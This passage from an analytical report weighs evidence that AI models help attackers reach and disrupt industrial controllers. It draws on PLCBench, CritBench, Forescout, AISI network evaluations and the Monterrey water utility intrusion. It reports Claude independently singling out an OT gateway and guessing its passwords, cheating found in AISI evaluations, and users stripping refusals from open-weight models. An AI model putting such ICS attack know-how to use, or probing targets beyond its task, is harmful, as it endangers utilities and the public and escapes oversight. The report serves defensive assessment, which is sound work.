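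Dragos and Waterfall both benefit when owners worry about attacks. The decline in attacks that Waterfall reported is therefore more credible than its forecast that they will increase again in 2026 and 2027. Dragos's evidence of mapping may be sound, but readers cannot check much of it, and the phrase about the last barrier serves Dragos's interest in selling monitoring.

### Attacks missing from the record

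Some successful attacks are probably mistaken for accidents. The small Polish heating plant was undergoing maintenance when its turbine stopped, and staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers. They reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Staff unknowingly erased the PLCs' logs when they restored the devices. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, and 30% of its investigations in 2025 began when staff noticed something odd, according to Help Net Security.

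Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden, because people notice power outages. They also cite a SANS survey of 330 people in which about ten, a number they consider small, reported a security incident that had degraded or stopped an engineering system within a year. But that is about 3%, and if even a fraction of that rate held across the world's industrial companies, there would be far more than 57 incidents a year. The ten include mistakes by employees, and people who have had an incident may be more likely to answer, so the survey can't be used to estimate the true total, but it does weaken the claim that few incidents are missing.

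Failed attempts are even harder to count. Researchers learned about ZionSiphon because they obtained a copy of the malware, but they will rarely see malware that its developers abandoned before using. If many groups try for years and give up, the attacks that become public make the work look easier than it is.

The record of recent attacks is also biased toward short preparation, because an attack that began in 2024 and needs four years of preparation will not appear until 2028. Sandworm could now be preparing a more destructive attack that takes longer, in which case its four months of preparation in 2022 would show only how quickly it can prepare a simple blackout.

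## Whether AI models can work out an unfamiliar process

The evidence on whether an AI model can learn how a plant works comes mainly from laboratories. The most informative test is PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026. They gave AI models access to a controller but little information about it, then measured how often the models could push the process into a bad state and keep it there. PLCBench does not test whether models can break in, unlike the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks or an experiment in which the security company Forescout used AI to develop attack code for embedded devices.

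### Real controllers and simulated processes

Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of four physical processes. Ten times a second, the simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC, collected its commands and calculated how the process would respond. The simplest process was a single tank much like the small town's. In the second, the PLC had to keep a temperature steady. The third combined level and temperature in one vessel, and the fourth linked four tanks, so that filling one also changed the level in others.

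The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model tried every pairing of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions or one hour, and lasted about half an hour on average.

Each model received the controller's network address, a short description of the process, a limited live view of it and a goal. It could write and run programs and use publicly available software for industrial protocols. The researchers did not tell it which protocol the controller used, what the control program contained or which stored value belonged to which device. An intruder who had copied nothing from the engineering workstation would lack the same facts. But a real intruder might also lack an accurate live view of the process, and could not be sure that the goal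 was achievable, whereas the researchers told the models that it was.

They recorded the network traffic and the simulated process separately and scored both by fixed rules, rather than relying on the models' own reports of success. Before the test, they checked that each pairing stayed stable for an hour without interference. They also checked that a script written with full knowledge of the system could reach the goal, so a model's failure did not mean the task was impossible.

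### Where the runs stopped

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for at least 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the process at the goal for at least 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

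The models reached the goal in 31% of runs. Of the 165 failures, 98 came before the model had read anything from the PLC, 62 came after it had changed a value that mattered, and only five came in between.

The early failures were communication problems, and they depended heavily on the controller. On the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, the models read data in 118 of 120 runs. They found the Beckhoff PLC's service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12. They found the Mitsubishi PLC's service in only 12 runs but read data in all 12. Each protocol appeared on only one PLC, so the test can't separate a protocol's difficulty from other features of the device. When the researchers replaced the PLCs with a software controller that used a single common protocol, the models changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and reached the goal in half of them.

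This early barrier is knowledge of a product rather than of a plant. Triton's developers faced a much harder version when they had to reverse-engineer a safety controller's protocol. An attacker could probably remove the early barrier by giving the model the right connection settings, which a copied project file might contain.

The small losses in the middle of the table are more surprising, because Green and colleagues found that matching stored values to equipment was very slow. Even SABOT, which automated the matching, needed a copy of the control program. The PLCBench models had none, so they had to change values and watch what happened. The losses were probably small partly because a program for one to four tanks has few values to choose from, while one for a refinery has thousands. The score also depends only on where a model made a change, so a model could pass this stage by luck.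 These PLCs also didn't separate permission to read from permission to write, though an owner could set that up.

After that stage, success depended on the process:

| Process | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that then reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 25 |
| Temperature | 36 | 20 |
| Level and temperature together | 34 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | 33 | 11 |

The models nearly always disturbed the two heated processes but often could not sustain the disturbance, because the control program kept correcting the process. They failed to cause even a brief disturbance in 14 of the 33 runs with the four linked tanks. Skeptics who doubt that such cyberattacks are easy would expect these failures, because the models could send commands but did not know how to make the effects last.

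### How much the models differed

GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was next with 15, followed by Kimi K2.7 with 9, Sonnet 5 with 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 5. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 pairings of PLC and process, but in all three runs for only nine of them. That inconsistency would matter less to an intruder who can keep trying than to one who expects to be caught after a failed attempt.

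GPT 5.5 failed ten runs, eight of them before it had read anything from the PLC. Once it had changed a relevant value, it reached the goal in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. Its other two failures were both on the single tank, so the process's complexity does not explain them.

The difference was greatest on the four linked tanks, where the model had to overfill one tank while keeping another at a level that looked normal. GPT 5.5 did this in all eight runs in which it could communicate with the PLC. The other models did it in 3 of the 25 runs in which they changed a relevant value. The best model in the test therefore had little trouble learning a small process and more trouble communicating with the PLC.

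These scores are not a ranking of the companies, because Sonnet and Flash are not Anthropic's and Google's largest models, and a larger model from either might have come closer to GPT 5.5. The 100-action limit may also explain some of the weaker results. Of the 48 runs that found the Beckhoff PLC's service but never read its data, 40 used all their actions.

### Seeing more of the process

Zhou and colleagues then repeated 90 of the runs, giving the models more information about the process. They used the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, which the models had little trouble communicating with, and left out the single tank. The models now received intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and a summary of recent changes, but they still had no list of stored values and no control program.

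In the original 90 runs, the models changed a relevant value in 86 and reached the goal in 38 of those (44.2%). With the fuller view, they reached it in 57 of 89 (64.0%). GPT 5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its runs, so the whole gain came from the other four models, whose successes rose from 20 to 39 out of 72.

Giving the weaker models more information about the process nearly doubled their success, which supports Green and colleagues' claim that such information matters. It also makes the theft of plant data that Dragos reported more worrying, because a historian or a set of operator screens holds much of what the researchers added. An attacker with a mediocre model and good data might do about as well as one with a better model and little data, at least on a small process. Zhou and colleagues recommend that owners let staff see detailed process data without automatically letting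 them change settings, but did not test this or any other defence.

### Recovering plant knowledge by experiment

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs full knowledge of a particular plant beforehand, because a capable model can recover part of it by interacting with the controller. They call missing plant knowledge and unfamiliar protocols "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries". Their evidence supports this for small processes, and it is the best evidence so far against the argument that a model cannot help because nobody publishes a plant's wiring and settings. The models had none of those details, and GPT 5.5 usually found out enough to succeed within an hour.

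Whether a model could do the same in a working plant depends first on how quickly the process responds. The simulated pump could fill its tank from empty in under 25 seconds, so a model saw the result of each change almost at once, much like the quick feedback that Lohn described in computer networks. The town's tank would take about an hour to overflow. If a model needed twenty trials there and had to wait half an hour to see each result clearly in the water level, it would disturb the town's water supply for ten hours.

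Staff would probably notice some of those trials. PLCBench had no operators, and the researchers did not measure how long staff would have had to respond. In 40 runs the model disturbed the process without reaching the goal, and each of those disturbances might have set off an alarm in a staffed control room. Most of the effort in Green and colleagues' two-tank attack went into avoiding notice. The PLCBench models did not have to do this, although the four-tank goal required them to keep one level looking normal.

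The protection was also weak. All the safeguards were in the program of the PLC that the models were manipulating, with no separate safety system, hard-wired switch or relief valve. The researchers set the models' goals just short of the points at which the safeguards would act. With the single tank, for example, a model succeeded if it kept the water too high, even if none spilled. Zhou and colleagues see this as a flaw in how the programs protect a plant, because a process can be in a bad state before any emergency limit trips. They advise owners to guard the whole dangerous range and to use independent safety mechanisms where the consequences justify them. The town's overflow pipe and hard-wired level switch would have made most of these changes harmless.

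None of the runs could have damaged equipment, since the equipment was simulated. The researchers say that they did not study damage, effects on a whole plant or the response of operators, and that they had set up the controllers to be reachable and writable. PLCBench measures what a model can do but not its uplift, because it had no human participants to show how a control engineer, or a hacker with the same software and no model, would have done in the same hour.

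Some of PLCBench's rules made the task harder than a real intruder's, because the models were not allowed to stop the PLC, change its program or send it rapid streams of commands. The attackers at the small Polish heating plant stopped several PLCs, which took far less skill than anything in PLCBench.

### Substation files and live devices

An attacker who has stolen a plant's files may not need to experiment as much. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests how well models handle such files, recorded network traffic and simulated devices from digital substations, where protective relays and other equipment exchange standardized messages over a network. In 30 of its 81 tasks, the model answers questions about configuration files taken from real hardware, for example by finding the relays that protect against excess current or comparing two versions of a file to spot undocumented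 equipment. Another 30 tasks use recorded traffic. In the remaining 21, the model interacts with a simulated device, and some of these tasks require it to open a breaker or change a protection setting.

The strongest of the five models, GPT-5.1, scored 95.7% on the configuration files with only general computing tools. It scored 85.0% on the recorded traffic and 60.1% on the live devices. Keppler and colleagues then gave the models specialist tools that handled the details of each protocol. The live tasks improved most:

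| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, specialist tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The models knew the vocabulary of the substation standard but often could not turn it into a correct command. They tried to change values that a device only reports, and they lost track of the sequence in protocols that require messages in a strict order. The specialist tools removed much of this difficulty, as PLCBench's common protocol did. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching for misuse. An attacker with good tools would therefore not depend on the best commercial model, but someone would still have to build those tools, as the developers of the 2016 Ukrainian malware built its protocol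 modules.

The scores for configuration files are good evidence that a model can make sense of the documents an intruder copies. But substations are an easier case because their files follow a public standard that labels each function. Many factories' control programs use a manufacturer's own format and labels that only the local engineers understand.

In CritBench's live tasks, the researchers checked only whether the device had recorded the change, such as listing a breaker as open. They did not connect the device to a simulated grid, so success did not show that a model could disrupt the power supply. In PLCBench, this would count as changing a relevant value, two stages short of the goal. CritBench also does not test whether a model could work out which breakers to open to cause a large blackout. Salazar and colleagues showed that this takes knowledge of the particular grid.

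### Code for the wrong controller

In PLCBench, a model could run its code, see an error and try again. *With power comes responsibility* (Cook and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could write attack programs from a request. According to *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026), five models wrote programs for known PLC attack techniques, aimed at equipment from three manufacturers, with three different amounts of information about the target. The researchers then tried programs on live controllers and found that general-purpose models could supply part of the knowledge such an attack needs. Zhou and colleagues list this study among those that used real PLCs without a working process attached, so it provides more evidence about knowledge of devices than about knowledge of plants.

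In an audit published in November 2026, Rashid and colleagues checked whether each of 883 of those programs used communication software suited to its target controller. In 180 of them, or 20.4%, at least one piece of software was for a different manufacturer's equipment. A model asked to attack a Schneider controller, for example, might use software that supports only Siemens' protocol. Some of the programs named more than one manufacturer, which left the intended target unclear. The share fell to 14.2% when the auditors excluded those and counted only programs that used the mismatched software to communicate.

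These mistakes are hard for a beginner to see because the code looks correct. In the subset that the auditors checked for this, 96.6% of the mismatched programs used real software and valid commands. None of the 28 human-written programs the auditors could compare had the same fault, but that sample is too small to estimate how often people make it.

The auditors did not run any of the code, so the 14.2% figure doesn't measure how many programs would fail. Some of the mismatched programs might work through a device that translates between protocols, and many of the other 85.8% may fail for reasons the audit didn't look for.

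How much this kind of error protects a plant depends on when the attacker discovers it. An attacker connected to the controller would see that it gave no useful reply and could ask the model to try different software. An attacker who had to prepare everything in advance might find out too late, as happened with the relay tool in Kyiv. Models that can test their own code can catch such mistakes sooner, if they have something to test it on.

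### Rebuilding a known attack

The largest reported time saving is in a different task, recreating a known attack, which defenders often do to see whether their own systems would stop it. In *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes an AI system its researchers built to do most of this automatically. A person enters a written description of the attack, and the system works out the steps, carries them out against an isolated copy of the target and corrects its own errors. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, it took three hours to recreate an attack with more than 100 steps. The laboratory says that such work usually takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

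Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test took place in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, and that the comparison between three hours and several weeks is the laboratory's estimate. No one timed a human team rebuilding the same attack. The researchers had given the model some ready-made tools. When one failed to get past a Windows security feature, the model recognized the failure and used another known method.

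That example involves ordinary computer hacking, as do many of the steps in an attack on a plant. The model worked from a description of what the attackers had done, so it did not have to find a weakness in the process or decide what would cause harm. The test provides evidence about the stage of building and testing an attack, but very little about learning a process.

PNNL's work bears on Langner's prediction about copycats. Security companies publish detailed accounts of attacks on industrial systems, and a model that turns such an account into working steps in an afternoon would help imitators as well as defenders. An imitator would need a target much like the original, or would have to adapt the attack to a different plant. PNNL says its system can adapt attacks to particular hardware and software. But the only industrial test the laboratory describes is the one on the water plant, and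 one of its researchers says trying other kinds of system is an important next step.

### Planning an attack on paper

The security company Frenos tested an earlier stage, planning the attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

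Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or tell whether the three best were the newest. The frontier models' low scores could mean that they plan badly or that they refused to help. These explanations have opposite consequences for security, because a refusal gives no protection if another model agrees to help. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject.

An attack is easier to plan correctly on paper than to carry out, because a real controller can reject a command and a real process can drift back to normal. In the Frenos results, as in PLCBench, a few models did far better than the rest, so the average would understate what an attacker with the best model could do. A Frenos founder told Sabin that the setup was simple and that better supporting software might have raised the scores.

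### Later models and real equipment

Stronger models have appeared since Zhou and colleagues ran their test, and CritBench and the Pacific Northwest trial used even older models. The scores from all three are best read as a minimum for what is possible at the end of 2026. GPT 5.5 already succeeded on the four linked tanks whenever it could communicate with the PLC, so newer models have more room to improve at communicating with unfamiliar controllers than at understanding processes of that size. A test of the limits of their process knowledge would need a larger, slower plant with alarms and staff.

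The consulting firm Booz Allen published a newer result in October. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. They found their way around industrial systems that were new to them, changed their approach when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. This goes further than PLCBench, which had no machinery to move. But moving a machine is still far from breaking it, which usually means keeping it in a harmful state while its protection and its operators try to get it out. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and it chose both the scenarios and the objectives. Because the models met every objective, the test doesn't show what would have stopped them.

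## Whether AI models help attackers reach industrial controllers

PLCBench started each model within reach of a controller. A real attacker usually has to reach the controller from the internet or an office network, getting past passwords, firewalls and sometimes a buffer zone. Most of this work is ordinary computer hacking, and AI models improved quickly at it in 2026. Attackers have begun using AI to try to reach industrial equipment, though no such attack is known to have damaged machinery.

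### Crossing a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill on two simulated networks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation a model could use added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. The best model still completed an average of only 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps.

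| Model | Corporate network finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released up to February 2026 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 of 10 attempts | No |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish both networks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability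 advancing?* AISI does not break down the seven failed attempts, so it is unclear whether the industrial steps were harder than the IT steps.

These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. AISI gave the models a foothold inside, the networks were small and contained deliberate weaknesses, and nobody was defending them. Setting off alarms did not lower a model's score. In July, AISI said it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It is unclear whether this affected the Cooling Tower result.

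An AI defender may slow an AI attacker down without stopping it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI defenders against an AI attacker on a simulated corporate network. With no defender, the attacker took over the network in the second of two sessions, which lasted about four hours. It also won against both defenders, but needed about twelve hours against one and less than five against the other, a smaller model. These figures seem to come from single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Twelve hours would still give human staff a much better chance to step in than four.

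In the fastest reported crossing, models in Booz Allen's isolated laboratory got from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend. FireEye reported that the Triton attackers were inside Petro Rabigh for almost a year before they reached the safety workstation. Nobody knows how much of that year they spent trying to reach it, and a laboratory network has far fewer computers to search than a refinery's. But even if a model took a hundred times as long in a real company, it would finish in little more than a day.

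### Adapting a known flaw to another controller

Forescout tested a different way to gain control of a PLC. The company already had a program that took over one PLC model through a known software flaw, and a researcher asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude could study the original program and a copy of the second PLC's built-in software, and could test its work on the PLC itself. Water utilities are among the users of such devices (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

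Claude succeeded, and the adapted program ran Forescout's code on the PLC without a password. But Claude needed a great deal of help from the researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped it analyse that part. The researcher also had to replace the first Claude model with a stronger one. The final stage cost $535.74 in usage fees and took eight and a half hours, spread over several days.

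After that, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. The researchers then tried to extend the program to keep remote control of the PLC, and one of Claude's trials permanently broke the device. In a plant, this would probably have stopped whatever the PLC was running and alerted the owner. That might not matter to an attacker who wanted only disruption, but it would ruin a plan that depended on staying hidden, as the two shutdowns ruined the plan of Triton's developers.

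Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have done the job sooner and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the PLC. If so, Claude gave an expert no uplift. The experiment can't show how much Claude would have helped a novice, because it needed help that a novice could not have given.

Some practitioners describe much lower costs. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who says an attacker can now afford to study equipment found at only one target because the work takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. Forescout's final stage cost almost 180 times as much and took about 170 times as long. Wieczorek may have had an easier task in mind, such as examining a manufacturer's update to find the flaw it repairs. Forescout's experiment is the better guide to the cost of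 a working attack on a PLC in early 2026, although it used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos Preview.

Forescout also notes that attackers usually have easier options, because many controllers accept ordinary commands from anyone who can reach them. But exploiting a software flaw can give deeper control. In earlier research, Forescout used the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides a movable bridge's safety system, but that took substantial expertise.

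### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files in late February and asked Dragos to help with those from the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write it up in Spanish.

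The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant and its offices and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT and had given Claude no information about industrial systems, Claude recognized the gateway and judged it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the OT network.

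Accounts differ slightly on whose idea the attempt was. Dragos stresses that Claude independently looked for ways in, while Help Net Security writes that the intruder told Claude to attack the gateway after learning what the gateway was. Both say Claude recognized the gateway without being prompted.

Dragos thinks AI greatly shortened the work. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder gaining access to the network. It also wrote a 17,000-line attack program, mostly from well-known techniques, and kept correcting it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that building such tools would normally take days or weeks, and here it took hours, but no one timed a human doing the same job. An intruder who is already interested in OT may also find it without much help. At the large Polish heating plant, for example, intruders paid particular attention to computers with "scada" in their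 names.

### Finding a target and understanding a process

Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial capability but make OT more visible to intruders already in an office network. Help Net Security disagrees. It calls the attempt on the gateway worthless, but argues that a model that can identify a gateway and explain why it matters supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose scarcity has kept destructive attacks rare.

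An attacker who has found a target is still far from understanding the industrial process. At the small town's waterworks, an intruder who finds the gateway learns which server leads to the pump, but not how to make the tank overflow. At Monterrey, Claude showed no process knowledge because it never got past the login page.

Help Net Security's own examples count against its conclusion. In its account of the Israeli food plant, the scarce requirement was knowledge of refrigeration. It says ZionSiphon's developers could not have identified an industrial target themselves, but they had already chosen Israel's waterworks. A model might well have helped them correct and finish their code, but that help would not have involved recognizing a gateway.

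Dragos's conclusion is more accurate but easy to misread. Uplift depends on the user, and a capability that experts already have may still be new to an attacker. Dragos writes that the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and that Claude provided it. Many criminals break into utilities to steal data or demand a ransom, and most of them presumably never notice the plant network. If models routinely identify it for them, more intruders will try to enter it, even if they understand the process no better than before. Anthropic also expects that better models could increase the number of attackers capable of pursuing such targets. However, a data thief who learns that a plant is within reach still needs a reason to interfere with it.

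We can learn little from the Monterrey case about what Claude could have done beyond the gateway. Models in PLCBench worked out small processes by experiment once they could communicate with a controller, so Claude may have lacked only the opportunity. The utility's decent password, a very basic preventive measure, kept Claude from getting that opportunity. Dragos, which sells network monitoring, nevertheless concludes from the case that strategies based on prevention alone are increasingly insufficient, which may be right in general.

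### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning about attackers who search the internet for exposed Siemens PLCs and target them with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. It is the strongest official statement so far that attackers are using AI against controllers themselves, but much of it concerns what might happen next.

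| Question | The agencies' answer |
|---|---|
| Did attackers look for exposed PLCs? | Yes, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings |
| Did they use AI? | Yes, to write and revise scripts; the agencies name no model and do not explain how they know |
| Did they reach any PLCs? | They read and wrote stored values, but the agencies give no number of victims |
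| What were they trying to do? | Probably study their targets and prepare to disrupt them later |
| Did they disrupt or damage anything? | The agencies report no case and list disruption, accidents and damage as possible results |
| Who were they? | Not stated |

The advisory is unclear about whether the attackers had already written to PLCs. The agencies list writing among the attackers' current activities in one passage, but in another they describe the attackers as reading values to prepare for "future write operations". The difference matters because anyone can read values from many exposed controllers without affecting them, whereas a write might move equipment. The targeted models include safety controllers, but the agencies do not report that anyone tampered with one.

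The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They publish no measurements, and the claim is more plausible for novices than for experts. The scripts used a freely available code library for communicating with Siemens PLCs, as FrostyGoop's developers had for another protocol, so a competent programmer could have written a similar tool without AI. AI would have helped someone who could not program much more, although the mismatched software that Rashid and colleagues found suggests that many first drafts would fail.

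Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, goes further in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), saying that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time" and that the rest of such an operation takes few resources once the reconnaissance is done. His claim is reasonable for an attacker who only wants to stop a PLC. It is less convincing for more ambitious attacks, because the models in PLCBench often changed a relevant value and still could not keep the process in a bad state.

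The attackers relied on PLCs that their owners had left exposed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, accepts that AI makes it easier to write scripts against PLCs but thinks the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to the controllers. A script cannot affect a controller it cannot reach, whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, the agencies warn that owners may not know their PLCs are exposed, because suppliers and contractors sometimes have their own remote access.

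### Incidents since August

Greig writes that in early August, two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions in which suspected Iranian hackers had targeted PLCs. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, adds that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a Telegraph story that Iranian-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days at around the same time, without affecting the country's wider power supply. Nobody has published what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

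AI's part in these attacks is uncertain. The scripts in the advisory target a type of device also involved in the attacks on American waterworks, and an analyst at the security company Nozomi Networks has medium confidence that the same group attacked in both countries. But no one has shown that an AI-written script changed the pressure in any town. Hackers linked to Iran had been using the manufacturer's own software to reach exposed American controllers since at least March, so they didn't need AI to reach them. If investigators connect the scripts to the pressure changes, the attacks would be much stronger evidence than the Monterrey case, because the attackers would have used AI to disturb a physical process.

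Experts who spoke to Sabin think AI reduces the time and skill attackers need to understand specialized equipment, which might once have required buying the device or studying its manuals, but has not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official quoted by Alspach, expects the main effect to be a larger number of ordinary attacks, since much of the past activity in OT required nothing particularly novel. Samuel Linares of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that models can guide even someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things there. The public incidents so far fit McConnell's view better than Linares's.

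Later warnings have added little about controllers. The industry coalition's November report repeated CISA's earlier warnings about AI-written scripts, according to The IT Nerd, so it is not evidence of a new campaign. Around the start of December, CISA published a guide to defending against ready-made AI hacking tools. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026), which summarizes a CyberScoop story, reports that incidents had affected government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It places the activity in office networks and the buffer zone between office and plant. The tools may therefore be bringing attackers closer to industrial equipment, but the article does not report that attackers have reached it.

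### Safeguards, restricted releases and open weights

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures did not stop the Monterrey intruder, who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Misuse is hard to block partly because the most useful help can look harmless. A network engineer, like an attacker, might ask what an unfamiliar server does or where its manual explains the login page. Stricter filters would also hinder defenders, such as the national laboratory staff who used Claude to recreate an attack on a simulated water plant.

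Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. But Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within about a month. OpenAI offered one version of its model with safeguards for wider use and another with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Anthropic's first selection frustrated suppliers of industrial equipment by leaving them out, even though attackers who reach a plant will exploit flaws in their products.

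Restrictions cannot protect anyone for long if a model of similar ability becomes available for download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers.

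Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, soon followed. The Chinese company Moonshot released it on 16 July, and the British and American institutes evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot later released its weights. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete that attack,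 three months earlier.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did not fully succeed at any of 41 such tasks, while the leading American models succeeded at 20. An attacker with Kimi K3 might therefore cross a weakly defended office network but struggle with a task like Forescout's. At a plant with exposed controllers or default passwords, the attacker would not need to exploit a software flaw.

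If AISI's estimate of the lag also held for Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would be able to finish it between September and December 2026. AISI had announced no such result by late October, and it warns that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But plants would struggle to use even a seven-month head start, because they are slow to update or replace equipment.
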